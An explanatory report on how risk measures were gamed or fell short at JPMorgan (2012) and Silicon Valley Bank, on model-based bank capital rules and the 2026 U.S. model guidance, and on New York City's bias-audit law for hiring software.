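| 27 January 2012 | $132 million | $66 million |
| First quarter of 2012 | $129 million | $67 million |
| 6 April 2012 | $192 million | $68 million |

The portfolio had tripled to $157 billion by the end of March. Between 27 January and 6 April, VaR rose by 45 percent under the old model and by 3 percent under the new one.

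JPMorgan also kept the $95 million limit. Since the new model had halved the figure, an equally strict limit would have been about $47.5 million, and the investment office would still have been over it. Somebody at the bank had recommended $70 million, which would also have been looser than before. Someone who trusted the new model could argue that the bank had always been willing to risk $95 million and could now measure that risk more accurately. But nobody seems to have settled the question in January. Ina Drew, who ran the investment office, told investigators that "everything can't happen at once".

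Drew ordered the traders to stop on 23 March. In early April, the press reported on the enormous trades of a "London Whale". JPMorgan replaced the new model with the old one on 10 May. Dimon told Congress that the new model had "allowed them to take more risk".

On 13 April the bank gave investors the lower VaR figure for the first quarter without mentioning that it had changed the model. According to *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn’t Require Prior Disclosure*, a news story reposted by Better Markets, the bank later argued that it had no duty to disclose the change earlier because it had reversed the change by the time it filed its quarterly report in May.

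### A sum where an average should have been

Hagan ran the model himself on spreadsheets. He said he never received enough money for a database that would load the trades automatically, so he typed in data every trading day, often for hours.

*The Importance of Excel* (Kwak, 2013) quotes JPMorgan's internal Task Force on an error in one of the spreadsheet's formulas. To measure how much a rate had changed, the formula was meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, dividing the change of 0.2 by the average, 2.1, gives a movement of 9.5 percent. Dividing it by the sum, 4.2, gives 4.8 percent. Because the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the formula halved every movement it measured.

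The Task Force said that this mistake probably lowered the VaR, but not that it halved it. The new model used different methods from the old one and included a component that nobody had tested or approved. It also gave some rarely traded contracts the same price from one day to the next, which made their prices look steadier than they were.

Kwak makes the good point that the mistake survived because it lowered the VaR, so nobody on the desk had a reason to look for it. If it had doubled the VaR, the traders would have had to cut their positions, and somebody would have checked the spreadsheets. Kwak infers that banks' VaR figures are probably too low in general. One case can't establish that, but the incentive would exist wherever the people who produce the figure benefit from a low one.

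### What the reviewers and the supervisor knew

JPMorgan's Model Review Group, part of its risk division, was responsible for approving VaR models. It noticed the manual spreadsheets and called the process "error prone". It also found mathematical problems and asked the developers for plans to fix them. Nobody set completion dates or checked on progress, and the developers never finished the work.

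The group was also under pressure. On 23 January Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends" in model validation, and the Task Force found some evidence that this made the reviewers hurry. Four days later staff agreed by email that, if the January tests looked all right, they would start using the model before the review was complete.

The Task Force was not independent, since a senior JPMorgan executive led it. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, complained that it was deferential to Dimon, the chief executive. That is a reason to be careful with its verdict on him, but less of a reason to doubt its findings about the model, because most of them embarrassed the bank.

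JPMorgan told the OCC in routine reports in January that it had breached its VaR limits and that a new model was about to reduce the VaR figure sharply, but the OCC asked no questions. Banks needed the OCC's approval for models used to calculate capital, though not for models used only to manage risk internally, and the Subcommittee concluded that JPMorgan should have obtained approval for this one. The bank made supervision harder by leaving data on the investment office out of its standard reports in February and March, but the OCC did not notice the gap until newspapers wrote about the trades. In November 2012, the OCC called JPMorgan's management of its VaR models "unsafe and unsound".

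### The measure that warned of $6.3 billion

Another JPMorgan figure, the Comprehensive Risk Measure, moved in the opposite direction. It estimated, with 99 percent confidence, how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. For the credit portfolio, it rose from $2.0 billion on 4 January to $3.2 billion on 18 January. Technical problems then stopped the calculation for five weeks. When the bank's central modelling team ran it again, using positions from 22 February, the result was $6.3 billion.

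Peter Weiland, the investment office's chief market risk officer, wrote that the results looked like "garbage", and later said he meant unreliable. The head of the central team replied that its model had not changed and that the latest increase came from $33 billion of new positions. Martin-Artajo disputed this. Hagan then suggested dividing the trades between this measure and another in whatever way gave the bank the lowest capital charge. A colleague in the central team advised him not to put such things in an email.

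The $6.3 billion estimate was very close to the final loss, but that was partly luck. It described a bad year for the February portfolio, and the traders bought much more in March. Zeissler and colleagues add that other investors knew JPMorgan's positions and traded against the bank as it tried to exit them. The measure was useful mainly because it rose as the portfolio grew, while the new VaR hardly moved.

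Other measures also rose, and the investment office broke its risk limits and loss warnings more than 330 times between January and April. According to Zeissler and colleagues, its managers acted on only one of these limits, which covered the effect of a 10 percent rise in the cost of insuring against defaults. The traders broke it on 22 March, and Drew stopped their trading the next day.

### JPMorgan's defence

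The bank's staff had a reasonable argument that the old model was too cautious. Losses should exceed a 95 percent VaR on about one day in 20, but Hagan told the investigators that this had not happened once in the previous year. If each of 250 trading days had an independent one-in-20 chance of a larger loss, the probability of none would be about three in a million. Trading days are not independent, because calm days tend to come together, but the record still suggests that the old model overstated risk in the conditions of 2011.

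It is weak evidence of whether the new model was right, especially for a portfolio growing so fast. SR 11-7 had warned that risk estimates can become too optimistic when markets are calm.

JPMorgan also said that it had planned the new model for more than a year, that new international capital rules had prompted the work, and that the model was not introduced to let the traders take more risk. Hagan predicted in his technical note that his methods would produce higher figures. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations accepted that the traders could want a figure that was both lower and more accurate, because they believed the existing models exaggerated their risk. It rejected the bank's account of the timing because the January emails show staff hurrying the approval to end the breach.

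The bank's next VaR model, later in 2012, lowered the investment office's average VaR by $17 million. The Subcommittee saw a habit of reducing VaR by changing the model, but the figure would also have fallen if the old model had been too cautious. *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013), a news story reposted by Better Markets, reports at least four models for this portfolio in about 15 months.

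### Approval on paper

JPMorgan had a review group, a written review, a list of required fixes and a formal approval. Several of the steps regulators had asked for existed mainly as documents.

| Step | What JPMorgan did | What doing it fully could have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Independent review | Approved the model with fixes outstanding | Kept the old model in use until the fixes were complete |
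| Checking the set-up | Asked for automation but did not follow up | Exposed the formula, if someone had recalculated a few figures by hand |
| Comparison with another model | Did not compare the two models' results | Made someone explain why the figure had halved |
| Back-testing | Did little, because the investment office lacked data | Shown whether losses exceeded the new VaR too often |

Recalculating a few figures would have been the easiest way to find the formula error. Comparing the old and new models would probably have been more valuable, because it could have revealed problems nobody knew to look for. JPMorgan normally ran a new model beside the old one for several months. In this case, executives had seen an email predicting that the new model would lower the risk estimate by 44 percent, but they took this as good news.

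Back-testing could also have revealed an understated VaR figure fairly quickly. If the figure is half what it should be and results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in 20. A couple of months of trading would usually show the difference.

Comparing VaR with reported losses tests the model only if the losses are reported honestly, and here the traders controlled the reporting. Credit derivatives have no single market price, and during the first quarter of 2012 the desk began to value its positions at whichever end of the dealers' quoted range made its losses look smaller. By 16 March it had reported losses of $161 million for the year, but at the midpoint prices it had used before, they would have been $593 million. A reviewer who compared the VaR with the reported losses might therefore have found nothing wrong. JPMorgan's investment bank held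 identical contracts and valued them with help from an independent pricing service, so more reliable valuations were available inside the company.

The traders' conduct fits gaming better than it fits the other explanations for why a measure fails to track danger. The VaR figure fell while the positions behind it grew, and this is gaming even if the people involved thought the old figure was wrong. The bank was already calculating a measure that tracked the growing portfolio much more closely, so the lack of a better measure cannot explain the gap.

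### The same borrower at two banks

One scandal can't show how often banks underestimate their own risks. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) looked for this problem in lending, rather than trading, across German banks.

Under older international rules, a bank held the same capital for nearly every corporate loan, regardless of the borrower's risk. From 2007 a bank could instead use its own models to estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that it would fail to repay within a year. A lower estimate let the bank hold less capital. Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 large ones chose to do this. Supervisors had to approve the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each of these banks had some loans under the new rules and others still under the old ones.

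This made a good comparison possible. Suppose a manufacturer borrows from two of the large banks, and each bank estimates the chance that the manufacturer will default in the next year. One loan is already under the new rules, so a low estimate reduces the capital that bank must hold. The other loan is not yet under the new rules, so the estimate doesn't affect how much capital its bank must hold.

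Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates of the same firm's chance of default in the same year were 22 to 29 percent lower when the estimates affected how much capital the bank had to hold. If a bank whose capital was unaffected put a firm's chance of default at 0.50 percent, a bank whose capital depended on the estimate would typically put it at 0.36 to 0.39 percent. Differences between borrowers cannot explain this, and the result held when the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year.

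They also compared the estimates with actual defaults. An earlier version of the paper, Behn, Haselmann and Vig's *The limits of model-based regulation*, reported that the estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. In the 2021 version, they calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the required capital for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

Some evidence suggests that banks underestimated risk deliberately. They charged higher interest on the loans covered by the new rules, so they seem to have known that these loans were not especially safe. They also underestimated defaults most where they had most to gain, for instance when they were short of capital. Alternatively, supervisors may have first approved the models that had done best on past data, some of which had merely been lucky. This could explain why the models did worse after approval, but it less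 easily explains why banks that needed capital more underestimated defaults by more.

However, banks did not cut a borrower's risk estimate when its loan moved to the new rules. The gap was widest for loans made after the reform. Behn and colleagues say that their paper is not about fraud or explicit manipulation, and compare the result to Goodhart's law. Building a model involves many defensible choices, and a loan officer can decide how much weight to give to doubts about a firm's management. If staff know that a lower estimate saves money, many small decisions could produce the gap without anyone planning it. The statistics cannot distinguish this from quiet manipulation, whereas the JPMorgan emails show what people wanted from the model.

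Behn and colleagues cite three other studies as confirming their findings in different settings: Plosser and Santos (2014), Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), and Berg and Koziol (2017). Plosser and Santos studied banks that rated the same loans. That design removes differences between borrowers, but two banks can disagree about a loan in good faith, so their disagreement is evidence of motive only if it follows their incentives. Begley and colleagues studied trading risk, where estimates can be checked sooner because a loss larger than VaR shows up within a day. A run of such losses shows that a bank's estimates were too low, but not that the bank meant them to be, since a sudden change in the market would have the same effect.

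Regulators now use this check to set capital. The Risk.net article *Double VAR breach in Q2 adds $4.1bn to JP Morgan’s market RWAs* reports that JPMorgan's losses exceeded its regulatory VaR twice in one quarter. This brought the total to six in nine months, and the bank had to hold extra capital for the first time in three years. Loans are harder to check because defaults are rare, so an estimate of default risk that is too low can look right for years.

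Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler rules that leave banks less discretion might work better. A fixed charge is easy for an official to read and hard for a bank to argue down, but it measures risk poorly. Critics of the older rules pointed out that two loans could carry the same charge although one was much riskier, so a bank could earn more by making the risky one. The model-based rules were meant to track risk more closely, but they relied on estimates from the banks, which would save money if their estimates were low.

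## Silicon Valley Bank and the 2026 rewrite of bank model guidance

Like JPMorgan, Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) changed a model after exceeding one of its own risk limits. JPMorgan could absorb the $6.2 billion its traders lost in 2012, but SVB failed in March 2023, within a year of changing its model. The failure started an argument about whether bank examiners had been checking the wrong things. The officials who now run supervision at the Federal Reserve think they had, and have given examiners new instructions.

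SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, as start-ups deposited the money they had raised. The bank put much of this into long-term government-backed bonds, which were very unlikely to default but would fall in market price if interest rates rose. The deposits were also a risk. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer, and about 94 percent of SVB's deposits by value were uninsured, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

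### How a longer deposit life lowers measured risk

Banks often measure interest-rate risk with the economic value of equity (EVE), which is the present value of what a bank expects to receive on its assets minus the present value of what it expects to pay on its debts. They recalculate EVE for a sudden rise in interest rates to see how far it falls. The size of the fall depends on duration, which is roughly a value's sensitivity to interest rates. A bond with a duration of five years loses about 5 percent of its value when rates rise by one percentage point.

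Deposits are a bank's debts, and a rise in interest rates reduces their present value too. Money left in an account that pays no interest is cheap funding, which is worth more to the bank when other funding is expensive. But most customers can withdraw at any time, so the bank has to estimate how long they will keep their money there.

Suppose a bank has $90 million of deposits and $100 million of bonds with a duration of five years, so its EVE is $10 million. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what happens if rates rise by one percentage point. Both rows start from the same values to keep the arithmetic simple.

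| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of bonds | Fall in value of deposits | EVE after the rise | Fall in EVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.9 | 41% |
| 4 years | 5.0 | 3.6 | 8.6 | 14% |

If the bank's limit is a 25 percent fall, it breaks the limit in the first row and meets it in the second, even though its bonds and deposits are the same in both. The longer estimate can be correct, since some deposits do stay for years. But if these customers leave after one year, the bank must replace their money at the higher rate, and its loss will be close to the one in the first row.

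### SVB's changes in 2022

SVB had exceeded its EVE limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, based on a study by a consultant and its own staff. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its 2023 review of the failure, calls the evidence for this change poor. Many of the deposits were new, the bank had little history to draw on, and rates were rising quickly, which tends to make customers move their money sooner. The new assumption made the risk look smaller, but "no risk had been taken off the balance sheet", and the bank soon exceeded its limits again.

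This was gaming, even if the managers believed the new assumption. Unlike in JPMorgan's case, no published emails show what the managers wanted from the model.

The board's statement of how much risk it would accept did not include EVE. It used only the bank's expected interest income over the next year, and tested that only against a gradual fall in rates. A committee of the board heard about the EVE breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board did. Managers who watched short-term income worried more about rates falling than rising. In March 2022 they began removing the bank's hedges, contracts that protected its income against higher rates, and taking profits on them. By July the hedges were gone. The Fed's benchmark rate rose from 0.25 percent in March to 4.5 percent in December.

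The bank also changed its liquidity stress test, which compares the withdrawals it might face in a crisis with the cash it could raise. The bank was about $18 billion short on the 30-day test at the end of August 2022, and about $23 billion short on the 90-day test a month later. Managers began arranging more funding, and in October they changed two assumptions, which together cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion. The Fed could not establish their intent, but wrote that changing assumptions "is not an appropriate way to restore compliance with limits".

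SVB had published its EVE results for ten years. According to Bloomberg Law, the bank left them out of its last annual report, two weeks before it failed, and did not explain why.

On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day. On 10 March they asked for another $100 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank. By comparison, the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review puts withdrawals from Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008, at $19 billion over 16 days.

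### What examiners wrote down

Federal Reserve examiners, usually working with California state examiners, rated SVB overall and on six components, including liquidity, management and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings ran from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient). Examiners could also issue formal findings, which are instructions to fix a problem. The table draws on the Federal Reserve's review and on *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Fed's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog.

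| Date | What examiners concluded |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | Funding was concentrated and could prove volatile, but liquidity rated 1 |
| 2020 and 2021 exams | The bank was breaching its EVE limits, but no formal finding on this |
| November 2021 | Six findings on how the bank managed liquidity |
| May 2022 | Three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | No findings from an exam of model risk management; overall rating lowered from 2 to 3, with liquidity and market risk both at 2 |
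| November 2022 | The bank's simulations of interest-rate risk were unreliable |

In August 2022, examiners finished an exam of how SVB managed its models without finding anything wrong, but in November they told the bank that one of its most important models was unreliable. The August exam may not have covered that model. Examiners noticed the problem because the model had predicted that income would rise with interest rates, but income was falling. SVB had not been back-testing the model.

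### Was the problem slowness or paperwork?

The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review places most of the blame on SVB's managers and board, followed by supervisors who underestimated the danger and acted too slowly. The Fed also blamed its own loosening of the rules for large banks in 2019, after Congress passed a law to give those banks relief, and a policy shift that put more of the burden of proof on examiners.

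Paul Kupiec, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute who used to work for the Fed, gave the Senate a different account in May 2023. He argued in *Supervisory lessons from the SVB Failure* (Kupiec, 2023) that examiners spent their time on models and procedures while the danger was visible in reports that anyone could read. Banks publish these "call reports" on their finances every quarter. SVB's reports showed how far the market value of its largest group of bonds, which it had promised to hold to maturity, had fallen below the value in its accounts.

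| End of quarter | Unrealised loss on these bonds |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | $1 billion |
| March 2022 | $7 billion |
| June 2022 | $11.2 billion |
| September 2022 | almost $16 billion |
| December 2022 | $15.2 billion |

The bank had nearly $17 billion of core capital. It also had smaller losses on other bonds and on long-term loans, so Kupiec concluded that it was probably insolvent at market prices. Accounting rules let it leave these losses out of its capital as long as it did not sell the assets.

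Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, agrees with much of this. In a speech in early 2026, she said that supervision had grown into "an ever-expanding scope of unfocused activities", and that this had led examiners and the bank to overlook or play down the risks that destroyed it.

The inspector general's evidence supports this account for the period after SVB moved to the Fed's large-bank team in 2021. Staff told the inspector general that this team paid more attention to risk management and its processes than to financial results. The team considered examining interest-rate risk in 2022 but put it off until 2023 to deal with governance and liquidity first. Other Fed staff had noticed the danger. According to *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the Federal Reserve's review, an internal report in late 2021 mentioned the EVE breach. A special report in June 2022 listed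 SVB among the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to capital. Yet in August examiners wrote that the bank's large holdings of cash and bonds reduced its risk.

Examiners wrote about the bank's concentrated, volatile deposits in March 2019 and mentioned the growth of uninsured deposits in a formal finding in November 2021, so Kupiec goes too far in saying that no supervisory communication addressed the bank's funding risk. Even so, the examiners kept giving the bank's liquidity a good rating.

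Before 2021 the examiners made nearly the opposite mistake to the one Bowman describes. They saw weak risk management but, according to the Fed's review, kept the management rating at 2 because financial results were strong and the weaknesses had not yet caused losses. They also relied on simple ratios. One common measure of stable funding divides "core" deposits by total assets. Core deposits exclude certain kinds that tend to move quickly, but SVB's large uninsured accounts counted as core, so the bank did well on this measure.

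The share of deposits above the insurance limit was in the same reports as this ratio and was just as easy to calculate. It would have put SVB near the top of any list of banks vulnerable to a run. Officials probably chose this ratio instead because it was familiar and staffing was limited. A single examiner covered interest-rate risk and the bond portfolio, and sometimes liquidity and models too, in two or three weeks.

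Some of the paperwork that Kupiec dismisses also proved useful. The November 2021 findings required SVB to improve its liquidity stress test, and the new test showed that the bank was billions of dollars short. Kupiec objects that no stress test would have mattered when customers tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days. No realistic cash reserve could have covered that final run, but the test had given more than six months' warning. The bank and its examiners explained the warning away by calling the 30-day gap an "operational" shortfall, although the Fed later concluded that the shortfall had violated a regulation.

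### Deregulation and the new review

Kupiec also denies that the 2018 law contributed to the failure, because examiners already had the power to limit SVB's growth or make it raise capital. He adds that the Fed's own stress tests would not have helped, because they assumed a deep recession with falling interest rates. Rosengren and Comati (2026) disagree, arguing in *Failure of SVB Oversight* that liquidity requirements, or any stress test with much higher rates, would have forced the bank to change its business. Kupiec is probably right about the stress tests the Fed actually ran, but the argument about liquidity requirements is harder to dismiss.

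Rosengren and Comati mainly complain that examiners acted too late. SVB already relied heavily on uninsured deposits and long-term bonds when it became a regional bank in 2008, and in its last ten years its share of uninsured deposits was close to the highest of any comparable bank. Examiners still rated its liquidity 1 until 2021. They acted only after rates had risen and losses had appeared, when the bank could no longer sell its bonds without revealing those losses. Credit ratings and statistical models of bank failure also reacted late. Kupiec's table would have given little early warning either, because the unrealised loss was only $1 billion at the end of 2021. EVE depends on assumptions, but it had indicated trouble for years.

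The Fed has since commissioned a second review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that Fed staff produced the first one quickly and with a limited scope. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators questioned the independence of the firm the Fed hired, Starling Trust Sciences, citing its apparent ties to Randal Quarles, who designed the 2019 loosening. Law360's *Fed 'Risk Aversion' Contributed To SVB's Failure, Report Says* reports that the initial findings blame a "culture of risk aversion" and scattered decision-making among Fed staff, not deregulation.

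Those findings are evidence against the idea that paperwork hid the danger. EconoTimes' *Fed supervisors knew SVB risks nine months before failure, Bowman says* reports Bowman's October 2026 statement that supervisors knew about the bank's main vulnerabilities at least nine months before it failed. If so, examiners saw the risk and failed to act on it, which is close to what the Fed concluded in 2023. According to the first review, the Fed spent seven months drafting an agreement that the bank would have had to sign. SVB failed before the Fed delivered it, with 31 findings still open.

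### New instructions for examiners

In *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, a memo dated 29 October and released the next month, Aiken and Williams (2025) told Fed examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and not give "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" that pose no material risk to a bank. In April, Guynn and Williams (2026) added in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* that examiners may issue a formal finding about a bank's safety only if the problem has already caused significant harm to its finances or would create "a significant probability of significant harm" if left alone. Examiners can still raise smaller matters as nonbinding suggestions.

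Bowman complained that too many findings concern gaps in policy documents, committee attendance or trivial breaches of limits, according to Starling Insights, which is published by the firm conducting the new review. Bowman added that examiners would continue to issue findings on risk management where appropriate. Examiners who have to explain how a problem could hurt the bank are less likely to spend their time checking minutes and signatures, and a bank with a short list of serious findings has less excuse for leaving them unresolved.

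Examiners would have found the new test easier to meet for SVB in 2022 than in 2021. Guynn and Williams say that a loss large enough to leave a bank without adequate capital at market prices would clearly count as significant harm. By September 2022, SVB's unrealised losses were 110 percent of its capital, so examiners could easily have met the test. In 2021, when the bank could have changed course more cheaply, rates were near zero and the losses were small. An examiner worried about the EVE breaches would have needed evidence that a damaging rise in rates was plausible. Examiners could have found that evidence, but the 2023 review had already identified a heavier burden of proof as one reason they were slow.

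Other parts of the memo would also have affected SVB:

- The management rating may no longer count for more than the others in a bank's overall rating. SVB's only overall downgrade, in August 2022, came when management fell to 3 and every other component stood at 2.
- Examiners need a senior official's approval to compare the same practice across several banks. One of these comparisons, in early 2023, was about to conclude that SVB had not justified its assumptions about how fast deposits would leave.
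- Examiners should normally accept the word of a bank's internal auditors that it has fixed a problem. They may check for themselves if the auditors are ineffective, as they judged SVB's to be in May 2022.

Bowman could fairly reply that examiners who followed the new principles would have marked down SVB's liquidity and market risk ratings as well, and would not have needed the management rating. That assumes examiners would judge financial risk better than they did in 2022. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that the ratings depended so heavily on examiners' judgement that they were often unrelated to SVB's actual risk.

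### SR 26-2

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on checking models. The Fed's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps most of the earlier ideas, including effective challenge and the comparison of a model's estimates with later events. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and encourages them to do more work on the models that matter most and less on the rest.

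The agencies also wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". This partly restates existing rules on the status of guidance, which a footnote cites. Under the same footnote, regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to "unsafe or unsound practices".

Banks have reason to welcome the change. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, Risk.net reports their complaints that they spend scarce staff time validating models of little importance. SVB's history partly supports the view that the old approach had become box-ticking. SR 11-7 was in force throughout, and examiners who held an exam on the subject found nothing to criticise, even though SVB did not back-test its interest-rate model.

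The objection is that examiners lose a simple way to act early. SR 11-7 gave them a written expectation to cite when a bank skipped back-testing, even if no loss had followed. Now they must show that the omission is dangerous. The Fed's April memo requires "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" for enforcement action over unsafe practices. But banks test their models partly to find out how likely serious harm is, so when a bank doesn't test, the examiner may lack the evidence needed to require it.

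This objection seems stronger than the case for the change, at least for a bank's most important models. The agencies could have stopped examiners from criticising trivial lapses and still let them insist on back-testing models whose errors could cause the bank to fail. Much depends on how freely examiners use the "unsafe or unsound" exception, which nobody knows yet because the guidance is so new.

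SR 26-2 does not cover generative AI, which produces text and other content, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. It still covers older kinds of AI, such as a statistical model that scores loan applications. The agencies called generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and left banks to decide on suitable controls. Those controls are uneven. Risk.net's 2026 survey of 44 banks found that a third keep no logs for their generative AI models. The agencies have also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, which will collect comments but put no duties on banks.

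### Britain and the European Union

Most banks in the Risk.net survey expected supervisors to pay less attention to model risk in the United States and more in Europe. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The regulator expects a named senior manager at each of these banks to take responsibility for model risk across the bank. The principles contain no exemption for generative AI. In the European Union, a supervisor can withdraw a bank's permission to use its own models to calculate capital.

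European supervisors also limit the kind of change that SVB made in April 2022. They apply a standard set of interest-rate shocks to every bank and look more closely at any whose EVE would fall by more than 15 percent of its core capital. For most deposits that customers can withdraw at any time, the European Banking Authority's guidelines let a bank assume an average of no more than five years before the interest rate resets. The Fed had no comparable rule for SVB, and its review lists the lack of interest-rate risk regulations among the things that hindered examiners. The five-year cap is crude and will be wrong for some banks, but a bank that has reached it cannot make its EVE look better by assuming that customers will keep their deposits there longer.

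## Bias audits of hiring software in New York City

A company may never notice that its hiring software is unfair, because it learns little about the people it turned away. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to measure the software's choices and publish the results. When the city began enforcing the law in July 2023, it became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial AI systems, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). The audits centre on one figure, the impact ratio, which anyone can check with a calculator.

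### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning or similar statistical methods to score, rank or classify job applicants and candidates for promotion. It applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines that phrase narrowly. The employer must rely on the software's output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

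Employers covered by the law must have their software audited every year. The auditor cannot have helped build or use the software, and cannot work for, or have a financial interest in, the employer or the software's vendor. The client still pays for the audit. The employer must post a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, and each group's results. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

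The law sets no pass mark. The department's question-and-answer guide, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), says that employers need not act on an audit, whatever the results. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but different agencies enforce them.

### How the impact ratio works

The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software selects 40 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants, the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. An auditor calculates 23 ratios, one for each of the two sexes, the seven categories of race and ethnicity, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

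Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. An employer with a ratio of 0.75 could therefore face questions, though the ratio would not prove that the employer broke the law.

The impact ratio only compares selection rates between groups, so it does not measure whether the software judges anyone correctly. In a large pool, a program that ignored the applications and picked 40 percent of people by lottery would score close to 1, and so would a program that reliably rejected the best candidates of each sex but selected men and women at similar rates.

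The lottery can look biased when a group is small. If a group has 20 members and each has a 40 percent chance of selection, the lottery has a one-in-four chance of picking six or fewer. The ratio of the group's selection rate to that of a large group selected at 40 percent would then be 0.75 or less. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, but a group of 20 among 1,000 applicants is just large enough that they must include it.

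When software scores applicants but leaves the employer to decide what score is high enough, auditors compare the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, for a ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 18 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.02 ÷ 0.18, or 0.11, which the audit would not show.

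The required figures leave out other harms too:

- **Age, disability and pregnancy.** The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. Software like that could have perfect impact ratios.
- **Bad judgements about everyone.** Consumer Reports' *New Research* gives the example of a tool that rated answers in German as competent English.
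- **Differences between applicants.** Gupta (2025), in *Regulatory Policies on Ethics Evaluations for Large-Scale AI Systems*, objects that the figures do not control for features such as education. A low ratio may reflect who applied, and a high one may hide unfair treatment of a better-qualified group.
- **People who never applied.** The law does not cover software that searches banks of résumés or invites people to apply.

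### Why the city chose this ratio

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Employers' lawyers and personnel departments had therefore worked with this calculation for decades. In its notice, the department explains its choice in one sentence, describing the calculations as "consistent with" those guidelines. It does not discuss whether these calculations are easier than the alternatives.

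The department published two drafts and held hearings on both before it adopted the final rule in April 2023. The second-round comments appear on its rulemaking page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023). Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits, raised problems with small samples and warned that unusual patterns of scores could make the measure for scoring tools misleading. Another commenter pointed out that nobody regulated the auditors. The department then added the 2 percent exclusion but kept the median. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing the Audits* that researchers also proposed other measures they considered more robust.

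This is weak evidence that the department chose the measure because it was easy to read. The department knew of criticisms and chose a familiar ratio anyway, but nothing in its notice shows that it rejected a better measure for being harder to administer. It may have wanted audits to match federal practice, which is sensible when the same employers answer to both authorities.

Lobbying better explains some of the omissions. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues studied the public comments as part of *Auditing Work* (2024). According to Gerchick and colleagues' summary, they found that industry pressure shaped the definition of covered software and the lack of attention to disability, pregnancy and age. When an employer knows applicants' ages, an impact ratio for those over 40 is no harder to calculate than one for women, so readability alone would not explain its omission.

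### Missing audits

To learn what a job seeker could find, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators at Cornell University search for information from 391 employers in October and November 2023. Most of the employers had hired Cornell graduates or were leading providers of internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to employers to ask what the students had missed.

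| Employers | Number | With an audit report | With a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The sample leans towards professional jobs, so it isn't typical of the city's employers. It also drew on a list that included employers already known to have published audits, which could make publication look more common than it is.

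Wright and colleagues explain why the numbers cannot establish that most employers were breaking the law. An employer with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not apply to it. It may be waiting for an auditor, or may have had an audit and kept the results private. It may also have posted the results somewhere the students did not look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can see that an audit is missing but cannot tell whether the employer was required to post one.

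The problem comes from the rule about weight. Imagine two employers that buy the same software and also hold interviews and check references.

| Employer | Weight on software score | Weight on interview | Weight on references | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 40% | 15% | Yes |
| B | 40% | 45% | 15% | No |

The software could do nearly as much harm at B as at A. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies to it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them, and all 23 could be right.

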